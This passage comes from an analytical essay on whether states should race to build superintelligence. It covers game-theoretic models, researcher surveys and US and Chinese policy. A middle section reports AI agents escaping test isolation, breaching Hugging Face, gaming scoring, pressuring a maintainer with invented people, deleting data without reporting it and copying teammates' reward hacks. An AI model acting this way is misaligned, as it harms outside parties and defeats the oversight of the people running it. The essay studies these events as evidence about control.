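The remaining world, Subversion, can arise only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If ruin is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses, and the laggard races because this raises its chance of finishing first from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other to do so. If the states were equal, that threshold would be 8.9. This supports Aschenbrenner's belief that a comfortable lead gives a state room to be cautious, as long as the laggard also fears ruin enough to pause.

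The thresholds change a lot with the assumptions. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to help win the race.

Ruin 8.9 times as bad as winning is good doesn't seem a demanding standard if ruin means that everybody dies. But the model favors restraint by assuming that a state that pauses will perfectly control whatever it builds. A state that doesn't know how to control ASI at any speed has no prospect of a safe win. The model also assumes that somebody eventually builds ASI even when both states pause, so the "moratorium" in the paper's title looks more like a slow, careful race than a ban.

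The result also depends on racing being fairly safe. If Tan's π of 0.1 for a racer replaces 0.85 in the same formulas, mutual restraint becomes stable however little harm ruin does, because a lone racer has at most a 10% chance of a safe win, while a mutual pause gives each state a 50% chance. But pausing against a racer now makes sense only if ruin is about 450 times as bad as a safe win is good. In the formulas, a racer gains speed from every precaution it skips, so a state that pauses against such a reckless rival almost never finishes first. Its pause therefore hardly reduces the risk, and the cancellation effect nearly returns.

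Roussel and colleagues build on the oldest formal model of the race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Teams differ in ability, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if ability and corner-cutting count equally, no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and every team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

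Making disaster worse than losing does deter these teams. If losing is halfway between winning and disaster, rather than as bad as disaster, two teams in the same example take every precaution and the risk drops to zero. Each team decides how dangerous its own AI will be, so a team that fears disaster can make its AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

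### What the models say about a rival that races

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, responds to commentator Hunter Ash's version of a common argument that deterrence can't work for ASI. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas with AGI "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

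*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a much lower figure. If neither side builds, nothing happens. If one side builds, it wins with probability π and otherwise ruins both. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, exceeds the expected gain, π times the value of winning. If ruin is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50% chance of ruin, as Ash says. If ruin is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Above the threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, and an agreement can hold without punishments if each side believes the other is complying.

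The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, since nobody loses if both states hold back. But the fear of losing does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose winning is worth 1, ruin costs 9 and π is 0.8. If losing costs 1, the post's payoffs imply that a state should hold back when it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is as bad as ruin, the threshold rises to 80%. Two governments in the same trust dilemma, with the same intelligence about each other, could make opposite choices because one is more afraid of defeat.

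Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with states that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. In an invented example, coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and accelerating alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating alone then gains the state 16, before subtracting the shared harm. If that harm is below 16, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which is another name for the trust dilemma.

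But if the rival accelerates, the state suffers the shared loss whatever it does. Accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 30% to 50%, which is again worth 16, so it accelerates even if the shared loss is 1,000. This is the cancellation effect, and it occurs in a model that people cite for the opposite conclusion.

| Model | Can the fear of ruin make mutual restraint stable? | Can it deter a state whose rival is certain to race? |
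|---|---|---|
| Tan | The model leaves this out | No |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Yes | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Yes, because a careful state can still win |

Much of the apparent dispute about whether a shared disaster deters a state from building is therefore about what its rival will do. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, but already being in a race matters only if it makes the rival certain to finish. A rival may stop after years of racing, or be determined to build the system before it has even started.

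All four models also assume that the first ASI is decisive, so a state that builds first replaces the risk from its rival's ASI with the risk from its own. If the winner can't stop the loser from building, the winner's ASI adds to the risk from the loser's, and ruin is then a reason not to build even if the rival is certain to go ahead. The post's author notes in a reply to a reader that the race can turn into a harmony game if a loser's uncontrolled ASI can also cause doom. Strategists who doubt that ASI would be decisive, but still think an uncontrolled ASI could cause shared ruin, should therefore find that prospect a stronger deterrent than Tan does.

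Repeated decisions could make restraint easier or harder. In the RAND researchers' longer game, the states choose again each round until AGI arrives, and careful development may yield more than accelerating along the way. In the example above, a shared loss of 10 leaves a net temptation to accelerate of 6. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive this round, states can sustain restraint when careful development yields only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. Restraint is thus easier to sustain while AGI still seems far off. In Root's model, by contrast, until accumulating risks are included, repetition makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes.

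### Whether restraint can change the rival's mind

A fixed *q* leaves out the possibility that the rival will slow down because the state has. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

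In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when such rivals would slow down without an enforcer. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time and see the other's progress. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research.

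The leader creates the danger, so if it slows to the pace of safety research, the risk disappears until its rival overtakes it. A rival that also fears disaster may choose to draw level and then slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low levels of risk, the firms can only race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research) can last. At high levels, all-out racing by both can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

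In one of the model's intermediate examples, each firm does 16% better when both pace than when both race. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. The disaster in this model only ends the firms' profits. A state would lose far more, which should make it more willing to slow down.

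Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm pacing itself for safety research moves at half the speed of one racing all-out, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Secret racing becomes more tempting the longer a rival takes to notice, which is one argument for letting outside evaluators see unreleased models. If the risk is high enough, though, firms can sustain pacing however long detection takes.

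*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is gloomier. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop in time. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. They always race to that point if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

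Faster detection can even backfire in that model, because it lets each firm wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing each other's abilities can also make teams less safe. In their example with two teams, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Inspectors in a rival's data centres would probably learn both whether the rival has slowed down, which is helpful to know, and how close behind it is, which may not be.

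### Making the builder pay more than its rival

If shared harms cancel out, a penalty that falls only on the builder should still deter it. Tan proposes that developers deposit a large sum before deploying AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader account fully for the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the harm global ruin would do to one of them, which Tan admits nobody could pay. But a smaller deposit would help. In the original example, a deposit of 10 would raise the point at which leading beats following from V = 10 to V = 100.

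It's hard to imagine Washington and Beijing handing such a deposit to anyone. The threat of attack has some of the same effect, because it falls on whoever builds. A 5% chance of a war in which the builder loses 60 adds 3 to the cost of the project and raises the threshold from 10 to 40. Unequal ruin would have a larger effect, raising the threshold to 370 if the builder loses 100 when control fails and its rival loses only 60. So it matters whether an escaped ASI would harm its builder most, which Tan leaves for later work.

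The other remedy is to share the prize. Promising the follower a quarter of V raises the threshold only from 10 to 20, and promising it 40% raises it to 50. The threshold climbs steeply only as the shares become nearly equal, and at exactly half nobody gains by going first. The follower would have to get about 49.7% for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. It would also have to believe that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would keep handing over half the benefits.

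## How much control a state could expect, and what losing it would cost

All of those calculations assume a value of π. The examples for Tan's model used 0.1, while Roussel and colleagues use 0.85 for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers.

### What AI researchers expect

In the best-known survey, conducted in October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered, roughly 15% of those invited. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same thing. Losing control is only one way AI could lead to such a disaster, so the second estimate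 should have been lower. The answers therefore probably depend a good deal on the wording.

Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent.

Neither of Grace's questions measures π. An answer about disaster from failed control combines at least three guesses: whether anyone will build ASI, whether they will lose control of it, and whether that will be disastrous. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%, and both see an 80% chance that somebody builds ASI. The first thinks the builder has a 75% chance of keeping control, and that half of all failures would be disastrous. The second thinks the builder has only a 10% chance of keeping control, but that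 one failure in seven would be disastrous. The first researcher's π is more than seven times the second's, even though their answers are the same.

The survey questions also don't specify that a state is racing to build AI. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing falls between the 5% median for extinction and the 31% that respondents to an earlier survey gave to bad or extremely bad outcomes. It's a reasonable guess, but it doesn't come from a survey question about racing.

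Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting what it will do, and even the most distinguished disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bales (2024) notes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that Bengio and Hinton take the threat to humanity seriously, while LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

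### A test that got out of hand

The respondents answered before AI agents had done much on their own. By 2026 there was more to go on.

In July of that year OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

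Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Most didn't need to, because they already had answers that would have passed.

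As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to. Staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May. Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service in early July, but the people who dealt with the crash didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and testing soon resumed. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Aguirre points out that an off switch is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, and this applies well before superintelligence.

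OpenAI's account also includes evidence that such failures are preventable. The company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. It found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also hadn't switched on its monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Greenblatt's team didn't assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's report.

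OpenAI has since paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, which a state in a close race might not do.

### A second incident in the same month

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, discovered that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity exercises had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise by seven models. Such action occurred in ten runs, nine of the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

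AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. A mistake in the instructions also made some runs look impossible to complete by the intended route, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

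METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception. The list shows that such behaviour is not limited to a brief period at one laboratory, but not how common it is.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, estimates how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

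| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are good evidence that frequent cheating isn't unavoidable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results give less support to the idea that the United States builds AI more carefully than China does. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did one from Nvidia, and the two worst models were American.

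Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent.

But agents that can see one another's work aren't independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. Tests of single agents may therefore be poor predictors of how a thousand agents with a message board would behave.

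Tests of different behaviour can also lead to different conclusions. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors when AISI turned off the model's filters. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in Gray Swan's ranking. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or Gray Swan's everyday tasks may not trigger it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI has also warned that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

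The public rankings don't include the companies' strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that AI's power is dangerously outpacing human control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sources said some internal models were difficult or even impossible to contain during testing. These people know more than outsiders, but worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Without published tests, it's hard to know how much their claims should lower π.

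### From present models to ASI

None of this is direct evidence about ASI. It could make control look harder than it will be, because OpenAI and AISI removed safeguards and set very difficult tasks to see what their models could do. The agents also left a detailed record of their reasoning, which developers can use to train the next models differently.

But it could also make control look too easy. The agents on the message board got in one another's way, misunderstood the scoring and wrote their plans down. An ASI that wanted to hide would presumably be more careful. OpenAI's monitors are useful only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Leading models can also often detect tests, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect better behaviour during testing. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, as decades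 without a nuclear war have done.

The human failures are probably the best guide to what would happen with ASI. OpenAI had monitors it hadn't switched on, staff whose warnings didn't reach the right people, and a reason to get its tests running again. A state racing to build ASI would have the same problems, plus secrecy. One of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this may be the last major warning anyone gets. If so, a government can't count on learning that its π is low while it can still do something about it.

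The evidence doesn't support a π of exactly zero or one. Zero would require something like the proof that Aguirre believes is nearly within reach, and one would require a method of control that nobody has. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. π also depends on who builds the ASI, how fast they go and whether they use the safeguards they have.

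A government that has to decide today can simply use its average estimate. A range matters if it can wait and learn more. Take the earlier government that counts a controlled ASI as a gain of 50, ruin as a loss of 100 and the project as a loss of 1, and whose rival will hold back if it does. Suppose it thinks π is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Building now has an expected payoff of −11, so it should hold back. But if research could first reveal which figure was right, the government could build only if π was 0.9, and its expected payoff would be 17. (This assumes that the rival waits too, and that the research gives the right answer.)

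### What an uncontrolled ASI might do

The consequences of losing control are just as uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everybody to die, and others expect people to survive in permanent subjection. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, examines whether people would lose power if AI gained it. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain great power and won't care about human welfare.

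Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients can do more too. The argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power is about power to do things, so it doesn't automatically follow that people would have less power.

They still might, and Bales describes three forms this could take. An AI could dominate people by illegitimately making them do what it wants, incapacitate them by taking away their means of building decent lives, or disenfranchise them so that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

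How much power an AI would seek depends largely on its goals. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share trade in the next minute has little reason to run the world, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might have reason to prevent even slight human interference. Bales thinks it's an open question how broad AI systems' goals will be, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

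An ASI might cooperate with people because it would lose less by trading than by fighting. If it used force, people would try to shut it down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales adds that trade can become a way of controlling people, as critics say of China's Belt and Road Initiative. Trade is also least likely with the kind of ASI that racers have in mind. An ASI that could easily defeat China would have little to fear from a war and might not need anything that people could sell.

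An AI that the state can't control might instead **leave people alone**. Bales points out that an AI has an incentive to control humans only while it needs their labour or fears their interference. A weak AI couldn't control them, and a sufficiently strong one might have no reason to. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", and isn't sure that it exists. If it does, an AI might dominate people while passing through it and stop later. This would do little to protect the state that built the AI, because the AI would probably be running on that state's computers while it was in the zone.

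Even an ASI with no interest in people could still destroy them as a by-product, as people do when they clear orangutans' forests.

The most hopeful possibility is that an uncontrolled ASI would have good values. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent being would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would arrive at the same morality, and that an ASI might understand morality perfectly but not act on it.

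Good values could also come from training. Bales mentions that an AI might learn to avoid certain ways of pursuing its goals, including ways that harm people. The Hugging Face incident gives this idea some support. A few agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. But one agent that had objected to attacking a real company went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The scruples these agents had gained from training didn't reliably hold up under pressure from other agents.

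What happens next therefore depends on why control fails. If an ASI shares its builder's values and is merely too fast for anyone to direct, like the staff of Aguirre's slow chief executive, people may be fine. If training gave it goals that nobody intended, people can only hope that those goals leave room for them. Racing makes this worse kind of failure more likely, because teaching an AI good values also takes time.

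### Whether the builder still gains nothing

The claim that a builder gains nothing from an ASI it can't control fares differently under each possibility:

| What the uncontrolled ASI does | What the builder gets | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Kills or subjugates everyone | Ruin, along with its rivals | Yes |
| Leaves people alone and unharmed | A wasted investment | Yes, but the builder loses little |
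| Trades with people | Benefits that its rivals can also buy | No, but it gains no monopoly |
| Helps everyone | The same benefits as its rivals | No, but it gains no advantage |
| Favours the builder's people | Possibly victory | No |

If an uncontrolled ASI harmed nobody, its builder would gain no weapon but would avoid the main danger of building one. If losing control always means ruin, the government in the earlier example should build only when π is above 67%. If losing control is harmless half the time, the threshold falls to 51%, and if it is harmless nine times in ten, the threshold falls to 18%. Two governments with the same π could therefore reach opposite decisions because one thinks an uncontrolled ASI is more likely to be harmless.

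If π is zero, the ASI would have to do the state some good to justify building it, because harmless failures aren't enough. With a 90% chance that it helps and a 10% chance that it ruins everyone, the help would have to be worth more than about 12. At even odds, it would have to be worth more than 102, over twice the value of an ASI that the state controlled. A government that cared mainly about staying in power might see no benefit in help from an ASI that had replaced it.

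If the benefits reached everyone, the state would also have no reason to build first. It could let its rival pay for the project and get the same benefits, with the same risk of ruin. Shared benefits cancel out in the comparison, just as shared disasters do. To justify building first, the state would need reason to think that an ASI it couldn't control would still favour the state's people, or that its own ASI was more likely than its rival's to treat people well.

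## Whether governments would see the choice this way

The arguments so far treat a state as one decision-maker that knows its own interests and estimates π as well as it can. No single person or body in Washington or Beijing quite fills that role. Companies build the AI, and politicians decide what to allow, but they learn much of what they know about AI from those companies. So a country could build an ASI it can't control even if doing so is plainly a mistake.

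### Companies and politicians

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. The government in the earlier examples counts a controlled ASI as a gain of 50 and ruin as a loss of 100, so if we ignore the cost of the project, it should build only when π is above 67%. Suppose a company's shareholders would also gain 50, but count a failure as a loss of 10 because that is what their shares are worth. They should build when π is above 17%. (This fits a disaster that bankrupts the company better than one that kills its shareholders.)

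Even executives who fear ruin as much as anyone may feel they have to build. With Tan's payoffs, when ASI is worth 100, ruin is worth −100 and π is 0.1, building makes sense only if a company is at least 90% sure that somebody else will build if it doesn't. If a company has three competitors and gives each an independent 70% chance of building, it should expect a 97% chance that at least one of them builds. So the company builds too, and its competitors reason the same way. Their government could make them all stop together, but if it leaves the decision to them, they will probably race even if it doesn't want them to.

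The companies also help persuade governments that a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about China comes from the tech industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Some lobbyists probably believe what they say. Nvidia benefits from a close race because it sells chips to nearly everybody in it. Its head, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", then wrote on X that China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Quartz.

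In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and built more missiles to close it. The United States was in fact ahead, as Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls. Satellite photographs helped settle the question because missiles are large and analysts could count them, but such photographs can't show how close a laboratory is to ASI.

Elected leaders also have shorter time horizons than their countries. Suppose a president with three years left in office thinks that racing carries a 10% risk of losing control, spread evenly over the next ten years. Only about three percentage points of that risk fall within the president's term, while the investment and rising share prices come immediately. This matters less as ASI gets closer, since a president who expected it next year would still be in office for the result.

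### Washington's changes of mind

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. In July, the administration released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Trump told an AI summit that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win, according to remarks the White House posted.

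The White House's AI Action Plan contains many measures to keep American technology from foreign adversaries, and the main ones include export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary. The plan also supports research on understanding and controlling AI, largely because armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The administration thus treated control as an engineering problem to solve in order to get useful AI, rather than as a reason to slow down.

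The Trump administration changed course on AI several times in 2026. On 21 May Trump called off a planned executive order on AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that tech billionaires had talked him out of it, although much of his own political movement wanted regulation. The administration then issued an order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two as a more cautious stance, though both also aim to speed up the adoption of advanced AI.

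Later that month the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use its two most advanced models. Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly" in response (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the previous year's strategy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a movement splitting over whether national security outweighs keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

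Both sides of that dispute were worried about foreigners. A government can think an AI model is too dangerous for foreigners to use and still be certain that π is 1.

In September, Amodei's call for a slowdown raised the question of control more directly. The next day Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but wanted to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and preferred to let the companies lead on safety. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

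Trump said people were exaggerating the danger. This differs from "better dead than Red", because he didn't argue that beating China was worth the risk. If he believes the danger is exaggerated, evidence about π might change his mind, but showing him that ruin would be worse than defeat won't, because he doesn't expect ruin.

Some evidence may have reached the US government. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super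 intelligence'* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so an official who asks whether the United States should build superintelligence will now have to specify that they mean superhuman AI.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

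| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The White House wants the controls to "monitor the alignment of models" so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accessing systems in unexpected ways is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. So less than three months after Trump dismissed the warnings, his administration was asking companies to guard against a small version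 of what those warnings described.

It was not asking them to slow down. None of the dated commitments obliges a company to stop if its auditor finds a model the company can't control, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The accord could raise π a little for companies that would have raced anyway, but it doesn't change the decision to race.

Some members of Congress have taken loss of control seriously. In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, met experts from RAND and elsewhere to discuss preparing for it and other risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), the participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten global stability, though they couldn't say when. But Foster and Lieu are in the minority party and can't set government policy.

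### Whether Beijing is racing

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more readily than the Trump administration does. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, alongside the United States. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework whose listed risks include that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. That November Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, days after the American Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI.

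Statements like these are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government planning a secret sprint would make them too. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them.

People who think China is racing often point to Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to ASI and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which used Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They place the announcement shortly after the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but Wu gave the speech in September, so it can't have been a reply. The investment covers cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general. Alibaba's ambitions are a reason to think a Chinese company might build ASI if Beijing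 let it, but they are no better evidence of Xi's plans than Meta's are of Trump's.

A memo by SCSP (2025), an American think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, has better evidence that the Chinese state is interested in AGI. It names two national programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and notes that the United States had no such programme by name. Xi also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

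Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who calls the race "the most dangerous fiction", could accept all of this. He claims that Americans made up the story that China is racing to build *superintelligence* and use it to gain lasting dominance. A country can fund AGI research and want to lead in AI without planning that. The second of the institutes says it wants AGI that is safe and controllable. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which would be unlikely if they were part of a secret project like the Manhattan Project.

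The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is Aschenbrenner's point that Beijing's attitude could change quickly. But this only makes a Chinese ASI possible, and on the figures used for the four companies, a state would also need to be 90% sure that its rival will build one. It would be hard to justify that much confidence when the evidence is two research institutes and a chief executive's speech.

The American and Chinese governments have had chances to ask each other whether they would hold back. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump has since held a summit with Xi. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), praised Trump for renewing at that summit his commitment to winning the AI race. That commitment probably convinced Xi, if he was unsure, that the United States would not hold back.

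### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has tried to find out how officials would choose by having people play their roles. In each of its Day After AGI exercises, ten to sixteen players spend two hours as the president's senior national security advisers, without preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis in two stages, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion and asks what they would tell the president. RAND's Girven says it ran 52 of these exercises in a single year, using nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

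*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to this question, which RAND ran six times. In the first stage, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

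Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving companies sensitive or even classified data.

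Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying, because those procedures are where somebody might ask whether the AGI can be controlled. The players did want to check the technical claims from China and the American company, but recognised that the government would need more expertise to do so.

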